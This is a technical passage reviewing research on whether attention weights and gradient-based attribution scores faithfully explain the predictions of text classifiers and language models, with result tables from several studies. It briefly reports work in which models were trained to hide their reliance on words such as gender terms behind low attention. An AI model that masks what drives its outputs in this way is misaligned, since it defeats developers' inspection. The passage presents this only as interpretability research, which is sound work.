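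Attention weights apply to encoder states, which can carry information from several words. Bahdanau and colleagues designed their encoder so that each state contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on nearby words, so a high weight at "film" may reflect information that came from "dull". A decoder also sets its attention weights before it chooses the output word, as the alignment experiments showed.

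In *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) found a similar problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. They used ESIM, a model that computes a similarity $e_{ij}$ between each premise word and each hypothesis word and converts these similarities into attention weights. They paired the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses, in which the kid takes a nap, has fun with her family, or simply has fun. The model correctly gave a different answer for each, but its attention maps looked much the same.

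They then differentiated the score $S$ of the chosen answer with respect to each similarity $e_{ij}$ and plotted $|\partial S/\partial e_{ij}|$. These maps differed between cases. The link between "is playing" and "taking a nap" stood out for the contradiction, and the link between "kid" and "her family" stood out for the neutral case.

The method also revealed a difference between two versions of ESIM. Given "John ordered a book from amazon" or "Mary ordered a book from amazon", the larger version correctly judged whether "A man ordered a book" followed, while the smaller one answered "neutral" both times. Their attention maps were similar, but the larger model's answer was most sensitive to the links between the names and "man", while the smaller model's was most sensitive to "ordered". These examples show that two models can have similar attention and use it differently, but there are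 only a few of them, the researchers judged them by eye, and taking the absolute value hides the gradient's sign.

### Jain and Wallace: weak correlation and alternative weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for attention to count as a faithful explanation. The weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on LSTMs trained for classification, question answering and language inference.

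For the first condition, they compared the weights with two scores. One was the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights frozen so that it measures the effect of changing a word without changing its attention weight. The other, leave-one-out, deletes the word and measures the change in the output. They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives averages, with a range where the classes differ.

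| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroups, hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI language inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

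A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The simple encoder in the last column transforms each embedding separately, so its states don't mix words. Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing causes the low correlations in the LSTM. That is likely, but the simple encoder's correlation is high partly because, with the attention frozen, each word's gradient score contains its attention weight as a factor.

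For the second condition, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the output hardly changed, even when one position had held most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and often found weights that had almost no overlap with the originals. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the prediction at 0.01. Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception, because a few words are strong evidence of the disease and moving attention away from them changed positive predictions.

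Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. But if the LSTM has carried information about "waste" into the state at "was", then "waste" may be responsible whether the attention is on "waste" or on "was". The experiment is strong evidence against treating attention weights as word scores, and weaker evidence that the prediction has several different causes.

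### Serrano and Smith: erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention weights show which states matter to the output, regardless of which words those states came from. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest so they added up to 1, and reran the output layer. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

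The first test compared removing the highest attention weight with removing a random one. In the main recurrent model, which attends to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. In 8% to 12%, removing the highest weight changed the class but removing the random one did not. The opposite result was rare. So the highest weight usually matters more than a random one, but often neither matters much.

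The equation for $s$ helps to explain this. If the model removes position $i$ and rescales the other weights, the logit falls by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(w\cdot h_i - s)$$

Even a large weight has little effect if the state at that position supports the class about as strongly as the weighted average does. If all the states were identical, removing or shuffling weights would have no effect. LSTM states may be nearly identical. Bastings and Filippova report that Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found them very similar, and that erasing weights changed decisions more easily after training had made the states more diverse.

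In their main test, Serrano and Smith removed states one after another until the model's decision changed. They ranked the states by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, by the product of the two, or at random. A better ranking should need fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it needed more. The product often did slightly better still, as expected, since for a single logit it equals the contribution $\alpha_i(w\cdot h_i)$.

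How much the encoder mixed information between words mattered here too. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder was convolutional and combined only neighbouring words, and after fewer still with no encoder. In that last case, attention ranked the states about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith didn't treat the gradient's ranking as the correct answer, because the smallest set of states that changes a decision may be smaller than any their rankings found. They also computed gradients with respect to attention weights instead of embeddings, so the result doesn't show that the gradient norm identifies the right words.

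### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text without checking that any trained model would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 weights and a single output number, so it isn't surprising that many combinations of weights give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

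"Attention is not not Explanation" first fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the classifiers. The F1 score fell by only 0.004 and 0.008 on the two news datasets, so the paper dropped them, because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. The loss was 0.009 on the Treebank sentences, 0.023 on IMDB, 0.039 on anaemia and 0.069 on diabetes. The second test trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. It varied little on the Treebank but considerably for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those patients less remarkable.

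The third test used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights identify informative words, they should improve this network's predictions. In the fourth test, a second LSTM, the adversary, was trained to reproduce the first LSTM's predictions with attention as different as possible from the first's. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores with different weights.

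| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights performed better than both equal weights and the network's own, so they aren't arbitrary. The adversary's weights performed poorly on three of the four datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that they are not as good an explanation as the original weights.

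This conclusion doesn't follow if the aim is to explain the adversary itself. An LSTM can attend to "was" because the state there may contain the sentiment of the whole review, but the simpler network receives only the word "was". Weights that don't help the simpler network may still be the ones the adversary uses. As with the student translators, the test measures how informative the weights are to another model rather than their faithfulness.

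The adversarial model's results also support part of the original criticism. On IMDB, its attention differed from the original model's by 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69, but their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.905 and 0.902 respectively. A single trained model can therefore perform as well as the original with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that such models exist, but found that choosing weights separately for each text had greatly exaggerated how freely attention can change.

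### Vashishth and colleagues: the wrong task?

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the dispute had focused on the wrong task. When a model reads a single text, each attention score depends only on the state at that position, so attention works like a gate that lets some states through more than others. In language inference and translation, the weights also depend on a second text or on the decoder's state. The researchers tested how much the models need attention by replacing the weights with equal ones. The table gives BLEU for translation and percent accuracy for the other tasks.

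| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| SNLI language inference | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Multi30k translation | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

Attention clearly matters more in the last two tasks, but the SNLI result follows from the model's design. The classifier receives only a weighted sum of the premise's states, and the hypothesis affects the result only through the weights. With equal weights, the classifier receives no information about the hypothesis, so its accuracy falls to about a third, which is chance for three answers. The drop shows that the model needs attention, but not that each weight measures a word's importance.

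The earlier correlations also count against the argument. Jain and Wallace had included language inference and question answering, and on those tasks their LSTM's attention agreed with gradients no better than on most of the classification tasks.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people said yes for 84% of IMDB reviews and 98.5% of bAbI questions, which ask about very short artificial stories. With shuffled weights, the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly but answered only 24% of the questions correctly. The human ratings measure plausibility. The drop in accuracy is more informative about the model, and again shows how much it depends on attention as a whole.

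The argument that attention acts as a gate doesn't apply to Transformers, where attention at each position also depends on the state at that position. Shuffling the attention weights in BERT's layers substantially reduced its accuracy, even on tasks with a single input text.

### Does disagreement with gradients count against attention?

The correlation results show that attention and gradients rank words differently, but not which ranking is wrong. Jain and Wallace themselves said that gradients are not "ground truth". For example, gradient times input can miss an important word because of saturation, and attention would then have a low correlation with it even if the attention ranking were right.

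They replied that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, except in language inference. But gradient times input estimates the effect of removing a word, which leave-one-out measures directly, so the two should agree whenever the estimate is reasonably good. Their agreement still shows that attention weights don't measure this effect, which matters if the user wants to know it.

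Kendall's $\tau$ is also a poor measure for long texts because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose only three words in a 100-word review matter, and two methods both rank these three first, in the same order, but order the other 97 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,656 contain only unimportant words, so $\tau$ would average about 0.06 even though the methods agree on the words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem but replied that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. However, gradients and leave-one-out estimate the same effect, so they can agree on unimportant words too, which weakens this reply.

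Neely and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, criticised the practice of judging one attribution method by its agreement with another. *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a follow-up from 2022, found that rank correlations among attribution methods in general were low, especially on Transformers, so nearly every method would fail if judged by agreement. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson's correlation instead, because tiny differences between scores can change many ranks. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves and gave higher agreement.

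The result also depends on the setting. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared explanations of text summarisation models and found that attention and DeepLIFT agreed more than any other pair of methods on one dataset of news articles, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Low correlation with gradients is therefore weaker evidence against attention weights than the erasure results of Serrano and Smith, because those results measure how the output changes.

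### The case for input attribution

Bastings and Filippova thought researchers in the dispute had not asked who needs the explanation and why. In most of the papers, the implied user was a developer who wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Input attribution methods were designed for this purpose and typically follow the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients instead.

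Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. A developer checking the attention weights could then wrongly conclude that the model ignored a word it was not supposed to use, such as one that reveals a person's gender.

Attribution methods address the developer's question, but they may not answer it correctly. In the German-English alignment tests, for example, gradient times input without smoothing did far worse than attention weights on the Transformer. Bastings and Filippova therefore endorse no particular method, and they consider a list of word scores an explanation only in a very narrow sense.

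They also accept that attention can be useful for other purposes. They cite a study in which attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster. They also call the role of attention inside a model, including what individual attention heads do, a perfectly justified subject of research. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the dispute with moving researchers from looking at attention maps to changing the heads and measuring the effect.

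## Tests of how well the scores identify the words a model used

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a BERT sentiment classifier applied to a film review that contains the name "eastwood". The gradient norm gave the name the highest score in the review, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a score in between. A developer can't tell from these scores whether the model has learned to link certain names with good reviews.

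Nobody knows how much each word matters inside a trained network, so there are no correct scores to compare against. Researchers have instead used tasks where they know which words ought to matter, or planted words that the model had to use. They have also removed high-scoring words to see how the model's output changes, and compared the scores with words that people marked as important. The gradient norm does very well on some of these tests and very badly on others.

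### Spliced documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues adapted the pointing game, a test from computer vision, to text. They cut newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews into sentences, shuffled them, and joined ten at a time into new documents, which a network then classified. If the network chose the electronics group, for example, an attribution method scored a hit when its top word for that class came from a sentence in an electronics post. They left out documents whose predicted class matched none of the sentences, which removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup documents and almost none of the reviews.

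Their second task used unaltered Wikipedia sentences. A recurrent network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. A method scores a hit if it ranks the subject highest. The table gives hit rates in percent, with the logit as the target score. The last two columns cover only the roughly 1.4 million sentences for which the network predicted the right form.

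| Method | Newsgroups, convolutional | Newsgroups, LSTM | Yelp, convolutional | Yelp, LSTM | Verbs, GRU | Verbs, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 21 | 22 | 66 | 70 | 27 | 27 |
| Gradient norm | 79 | 25 | 68 | 67 | 48 | 63 |
| Gradient times input | 89 | 59 | 86 | 81 | 81 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 89 | 60 | 87 | 85 | 90 | 78 |
| Zeroing one word | 82 | 60 | 61 | 74 | 91 | 86 |
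| LRP | 89 | 79 | 86 | 91 | 90 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 89 | 83 | 91 | 93 | 62 | 67 |

The gradient norm finds the right newsgroup sentence 79% of the time for the convolutional network but only 25% for the LSTM, barely better than picking a word at random. On the Yelp reviews, it is no better than chance for the LSTM and hardly better for the convolutional network. For verbs, it does worse than always choosing the word just before the verb, which is the subject 66% of the time.

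Poerner and colleagues attribute these failures to the norm's lack of a sign. A spliced review usually contains both praise and complaints, and a complaint can have as large a norm as praise even if the network classified the document as positive. The words with the largest norms may therefore be ones that express an opinion and still be misses half the time. Verb agreement raises the same problem when a sentence contains both singular and plural nouns.

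The missing sign doesn't explain all the low hit rates. Gradient times input has a sign, yet its hit rate for the newsgroup LSTM is 20 points below that of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Poerner and colleagues had attributed this gap to saturation, but integrated gradients, which should correct for saturation, scored only one point higher. They suspected that their 50 integration steps were too few, as in the earlier example of the saturated recurrent unit.

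The convolutional network is easier to explain because pooling leaves many words with a norm of zero, which rules out much of the document.

When the network predicted the wrong verb form, the researchers looked for the cause of the error. They expected the highest-scoring word to be a noun with the wrongly predicted number, such as a plural noun near a singular subject. LRP gave the highest score to such a noun 58% of the time for the GRU and 52% for the LSTM. The gradient norm did so 9% and 19% of the time, compared with 12% for random words.

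Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that these built-in answers are imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and the subject isn't always the only clue to the verb. In "few if any events in history", "few" already signals a plural. The researchers argue that such exceptions make the absolute hit rates unreliable but don't invalidate the comparison between methods. That is reasonable if the exceptions affect all methods alike. But if a network used "few", the test would penalize a method that correctly reported this and reward one that wrongly chose "events".

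### Adding and subtracting numbers

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* used a simpler task that allows a more exact test. It trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each input in the sequence is a vector with two entries. At two positions, the first entry is one of the numbers to add or subtract, and the second is zero. At all other positions, the first entry is zero and the second is a random number that the network should ignore.

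If the network computes $n_a - n_b$, the first number contributes $n_a$ and the second contributes $-n_b$. Across many sequences, a correct method's score for the first number should have a correlation of 1 with $n_a$, and its score for the second should have a correlation of −1 with $n_b$. Its scores at all other positions should be close to zero. The researchers trained 50 networks for each task and averaged the results. All four methods in the table had correlations above 0.999 with both numbers for addition, but only two also passed the subtraction test.

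| Method | Correlation with $n_a$ | Correlation with $n_b$ | Share of scores at the two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| LRP | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Zeroing one input | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

The researchers say zeroing failed because it produces inputs unlike those in training, which always contained two relevant numbers. An all-zero vector is also new to the network, because every training vector has one nonzero entry. This may be why zeroing irrelevant inputs still changed the output, so that the two correct positions received only a quarter of the total score. Zeroing works better for addition because the network doesn't have to keep track of which number came first.

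The task strongly favours gradient times input. The function $n_a - n_b$ has a slope of 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, whatever their values. Multiplying the slopes by the numbers gives exactly $n_a$ and $-n_b$, so the method is bound to succeed on any network that has learned the function closely. The task has no interaction between inputs, such as that between "not" and "good", and the output never levels off as a confident classifier's probability does. The researchers describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

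They left the gradient norm out of the table because it performed poorly, and the same calculation explains why. A network that adds up the first entries has the gradient $(1, 0)$ at every position, so all the norms are equal and don't show which positions hold the two numbers or how large the numbers are.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues tested ordinary text classifiers by giving them a shortcut to learn. They took two datasets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, and enlarged each by 20% with altered examples in which invented tokens determined the label regardless of the rest of the text.

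They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, the token #0 or #1 alone determines the label. In the second, #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is also present. The third requires both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the last two, they also put single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a model couldn't learn to rely on one token alone.

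The researchers checked that the models had learned the shortcuts by testing them on texts that each contained one. BERT and a bidirectional LSTM were both right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. The rest of the text therefore didn't reveal the label, so BERT and the LSTM must have used the planted tokens. This is stronger evidence than spliced documents provide, because with those, researchers can only assume that the network used a sentence from the right group.

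Precision is the share of a method's top-scoring tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets. Integrated gradients uses the mask token as its baseline for BERT and all zeros for the LSTM, and LIME uses 3,000 altered texts.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
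|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, signed mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, signed mean of the gradient | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
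| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On BERT, the gradient norm finds almost every planted token and does better than methods that need much more computation. On the LSTM, gradient times input does better than the norm. The norm's precision of about 0.5 for two-token shortcuts suggests that it often finds one token and misses the other. In the toxic comments, finding both parts of a token-in-context shortcut meant going down to the 26th token in the ranking on average.

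Bastings and colleagues suggest that the norm works well on BERT because the model's residual connections, which carry information around each layer, make the gradients less noisy. But gradient times input uses the same gradients and fails, so there must be another reason for the difference between the two methods.

BERT's normalisation step is a likely one. Before the first layer, BERT takes the vector $x$ at each position, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. Adding the same constant $a$ to every entry, or multiplying them all by a positive number $b$, therefore leaves the output practically unchanged. If $F(bx + a) = F(x)$, then differentiating with respect to $a$ and $b$ gives

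$$\sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = 0, \qquad \nabla F \cdot x = 0$$

The first equation means that the signed mean of the gradient is close to zero for every token, important or not. The second means that gradient times input is also close to zero for every token, provided that $x$ is the full vector, including the position information that BERT adds to each word embedding. Both rankings then depend on tiny numerical residues. The gradient norm doesn't have this problem because squared derivatives can't cancel.

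This would also explain why integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The path to zero only shortens the vectors, and the normalisation undoes that, so the path adds no information. Using the mask token as the baseline avoids this because the path changes the vectors' direction. Using the padding token does too, but its average precision was 0.36, compared with 0.65 for the mask token.

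On BERT, it therefore matters greatly how the derivatives are combined into one score, although the L1 and L2 norms gave the same results. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021), who used signed means, found single-token shortcuts in only 12% to 13% of cases.

The test suits the gradient norm in one respect, because a planted token decides the label by itself. The output is very sensitive at that position, and no other word matters nearly as much. Ordinary evidence is weaker and more spread out, so success on planted tokens doesn't guarantee success on a review that mixes praise and criticism. The results were similar in a second version of the test, where the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label. The results come from a single training run of each model.

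### Deleting words

Planting shortcuts requires training a new model. Deletion tests work on any existing model, and researchers used them to compare many of the methods described earlier. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two standard versions. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability of the predicted class $j$ for text $x$, and $r$ is the set of words that a method picks out, then

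$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. If removing them lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.55. A high value means that the selected words influenced the prediction. The other measure, sufficiency, checks whether the selected words alone contain enough evidence for the model to reach its prediction.

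The two measures can give conflicting results. If a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", a method that picks only "excellent" may do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Both measures also have the weakness that removing words leaves broken sentences, and both favour methods that choose words by removing them.

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* made this advantage explicit. The researchers used the bidirectional sentiment LSTM of Li and colleagues and deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. In sentences the model had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first, which should lower its accuracy. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first, which should raise it. They then rescaled the results so that 0 was the effect of deleting random words and 100 was the effect of deleting words chosen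 by how much the probability changed when their embeddings were zeroed.

| Method | Highest first, fall in accuracy | Lowest first, rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| LRP | 97 | 49 |
| Zeroing, change in probability | 100 | 100 |

The norm does worse than random deletion in the last column because its lowest scores belong to words that hardly matter, such as "the". Correcting a wrong prediction requires removing words that count against the right class, which an unsigned score can't identify.

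Contextual decomposition failed at subtraction in the arithmetic test, but on sentences it comes close to the best methods, while gradient times input falls well behind. The arithmetic test therefore poorly predicts how a method performs on sentences.

How LRP treats the gates also changes the ranking. Poerner and colleagues describe a similar deletion test by Ancona and colleagues (2017) on a two-class sentiment LSTM, in which word removal and the signed gradient methods tied for first place, with LRP behind. Ancona and colleagues passed relevance through the gates by ordinary backpropagation instead of treating the gates as fixed weights, so their result applies to a different version of LRP.

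### Masking and human rationales

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova and colleagues (2020) compared methods on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, using language inference and the sentiment of film reviews and tweets as tasks. They masked the 10% of words that a method scored highest, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and reduced the curve of the model's performance to one number. A lower number is better because it means performance fell sooner as words were masked.

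All three datasets also include rationales, the words that people marked as supporting the answer. Atanasova and colleagues measured agreement with these rationales using average precision, which is high when the marked words are near the top of a method's ranking. The table gives the results for language inference. A random ranking scores 56.1 on masking and 0.297 on agreement.

| Method | Masking, BERT | Masking, convolutional | Masking, LSTM | Agreement, BERT |
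|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 38.0 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 0.615 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm of the products | 37.1 | 31.6 | 38.0 | 0.624 |
| Gradient times input, mean of the products | 57.0 | 47.1 | 49.5 | 0.356 |
| Zeroing one word | 55.2 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 56.2 | 51.9 | 0.465 |

The third row is ordinary gradient times input, because averaging the products of derivative and embedding entry gives the same word ranking as summing them. The second row uses the L2 norm instead, which discards the signs. With this change alone, the ranking on BERT goes from no better than random to the best in the table.

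For the plain gradient, the mean and the norm gave almost the same masking result on BERT, 38.0 in both cases. Atanasova and colleagues probably averaged absolute values, which would explain why this mean did not fail as the signed mean did in the shortcut tests. Their results for guided backpropagation support this. That method changes gradients only at ReLUs, and BERT's layers use a smoother function instead, so on BERT it should return the plain gradient. Its norm did score 38.0, but its mean scored 53.4, close to random, most likely because this mean kept the signs and the plain gradient's mean didn't.

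The table's results for zeroing a word are harder to explain. The method is barely better than random here, and on film reviews with BERT it was much worse than random. It should do well when the test masks words, because it directly measures the effect of removing a word, and it was the best method in the deletion test on sentiment. The method replaces a word with zeros, while the test uses a mask token, but it is unclear whether that difference is enough to explain the poor results.

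The film reviews are also a weak test because the results varied so much between training runs. The gradient norm averaged 49.1 on BERT, with a standard deviation of 9.2, while random scores averaged 49.3. The reviews are about 835 tokens long, compared with 27 for the language inference examples.

Agreement with rationales measures plausibility, as both ERASER and Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge. DeYoung and colleagues also point out that annotators may mark only enough evidence to support an answer, so a method can lose points for finding a real but unmarked clue. They therefore collected more complete annotations for some of their seven datasets. On the six datasets where they measured it, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

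Agreement can be misleading, because gradient norms achieve some of it even on untrained models. Atanasova and colleagues computed gradient norms for LSTMs with random weights and got an average precision of 0.410 on language inference, compared with 0.502 for trained LSTMs. Over half of the trained models' advantage over a random ranking therefore does not come from what they learned about the task.

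Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient-based methods performed best overall, based on an average across agreement with people, the masking test and three other properties. LIME, Shapley values and word removal did better on one of these, which was how well the scores indicate the model's confidence. The masking results are more relevant than the average to someone who wants to know which words the model used.

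### Language models

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) extended the verb agreement test to larger models. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular. "Consultant" is a cue for this, and "parents" is an attractor, a noun that points to the wrong form. If the model predicts the singular, a method passes when the highest-scoring cue ranks above the highest-scoring attractor. If the model predicts the plural, the attractor should rank above the cue. A similar test uses pronouns and the gender of the people they might refer to.

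Which verb a model predicts also depends on the verb's meaning. For example, after "At the polling station people", the words "polling station" help a model predict "vote" rather than "sing". To exclude such evidence, Ding and Koehn replaced the model's output layer with one trained only to distinguish singular from plural, or masculine from feminine. Contrastive explanations later addressed the same problem by subtracting one word's logit from another's.

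The table gives the share of cases that passed, where chance is about 0.5. All three methods use the dot product with the embedding. Smoothing uses 30 noisy copies, and integrated gradients uses 100 steps.

| Model and method | Number, newspaper text | Number, constructed sentences | Gender, long documents | Gender, constructed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient times input | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
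| LSTM, smoothed | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, smoothed | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Without smoothing, gradient times input does worse than chance on the LSTM in all four tests. By contrast, its hit rate was 73% on the small LSTM of Poerner and colleagues, so results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Smoothing greatly improves the results on both models, as it did in the word alignment experiments. In a preliminary study, Ding and Koehn found the gradient norm much worse than gradient times input.

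The test counts any noun with the right grammatical number as a cue, so it doesn't assume that the model uses the subject. In one sentence beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", all three methods gave "recovery" the highest score among the cues, although the subject is "fact". The model may have chosen the right verb form because of "recovery", in which case a test that required the subject to score highest would have counted a correct explanation as a failure.

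Ding and Koehn tested faithfulness by measuring how consistent the scores were. In the first test, they replaced words with others of the same gender, such as "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy", and correlated the scores before and after. In the second, they trained a smaller model to imitate the original and correlated the two models' scores for the same text.

On the Transformer, smoothed scores were the most consistent, with average correlations of 0.60 to 0.78 after word replacement and 0.57 to 0.69 between models. Unsmoothed gradient times input had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.29 between models. Smoothing didn't help the other designs in the same way. On a quasi-recurrent network, which combines convolution with a simple recurrent step, smoothed scores passed the constructed gender test 79% of the time but had a correlation of only about 0.2 after word replacement.

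The second test assumes that a model trained to imitate another also works like it internally. The imitation of the 16-layer Transformer had only 4 layers and 61% fewer parameters, so faithful explanations of the two could differ. A method can also be consistent without being faithful. For example, a method that always gave the last word the highest score would be perfectly consistent, even though it ignored the model.

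### Where the gradient norm wins and loses

The table compares the gradient norm with ordinary gradient times input. Higher is better except for masking.

| Test and task | Model | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, newsgroups | Convolutional | 79% | 89% | Gradient times input |
| Pointing game, newsgroups | LSTM | 25% | 59% | Gradient times input |
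| Pointing game, Yelp reviews | LSTM | 67% | 81% | Gradient times input |
| Pointing game, subject of the verb | LSTM | 63% | 73% | Gradient times input |
| Addition and subtraction | LSTM | Poor | Correlations above 0.97 in size | Gradient times input |
| Planted single token | LSTM | 0.77 | 1.00 | Gradient times input |
| Planted single token | BERT | 0.99 | 0.43 | Norm |
| Planted ordered pair | LSTM | 0.53 | 0.87 | Gradient times input |
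| Planted ordered pair | BERT | 0.99 | 0.43 | Norm |
| Deleting up to three words, sentiment | LSTM | 35 | 66 | Gradient times input |
| Masking, language inference (lower is better) | Convolutional | 34.2 | 47.1 | Norm |
| Masking, language inference (lower is better) | LSTM | 38.3 | 49.5 | Norm |
| Masking, language inference (lower is better) | BERT | 38.0 | 57.0 | Norm |
| Human rationales, language inference | BERT | 0.615 | 0.356 | Norm |
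| Cues and attractors | Language models | Much worse | 0.24–0.78 | Gradient times input |

The tests disagree mostly because they differ in whether they require signed scores and in which model they use. Spliced reviews and sentences with attractors contain evidence for both answers, and the norm has no sign to show which answer a word supports. When a planted token alone decides the label, finding the most sensitive position is enough. The model matters because BERT's normalisation probably removes most of the information from gradient times input. The norm's success on BERT therefore doesn't mean that it will work on every Transformer, and Ding and Koehn's results suggest that it doesn't.

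The LSTM results for deletion and masking still conflict. Gradient times input does clearly better when researchers delete up to three words from sentiment sentences, but clearly worse when they mask up to all the words in language inference. The two tests differ in task, number of words deleted or masked, replacement and performance measure, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

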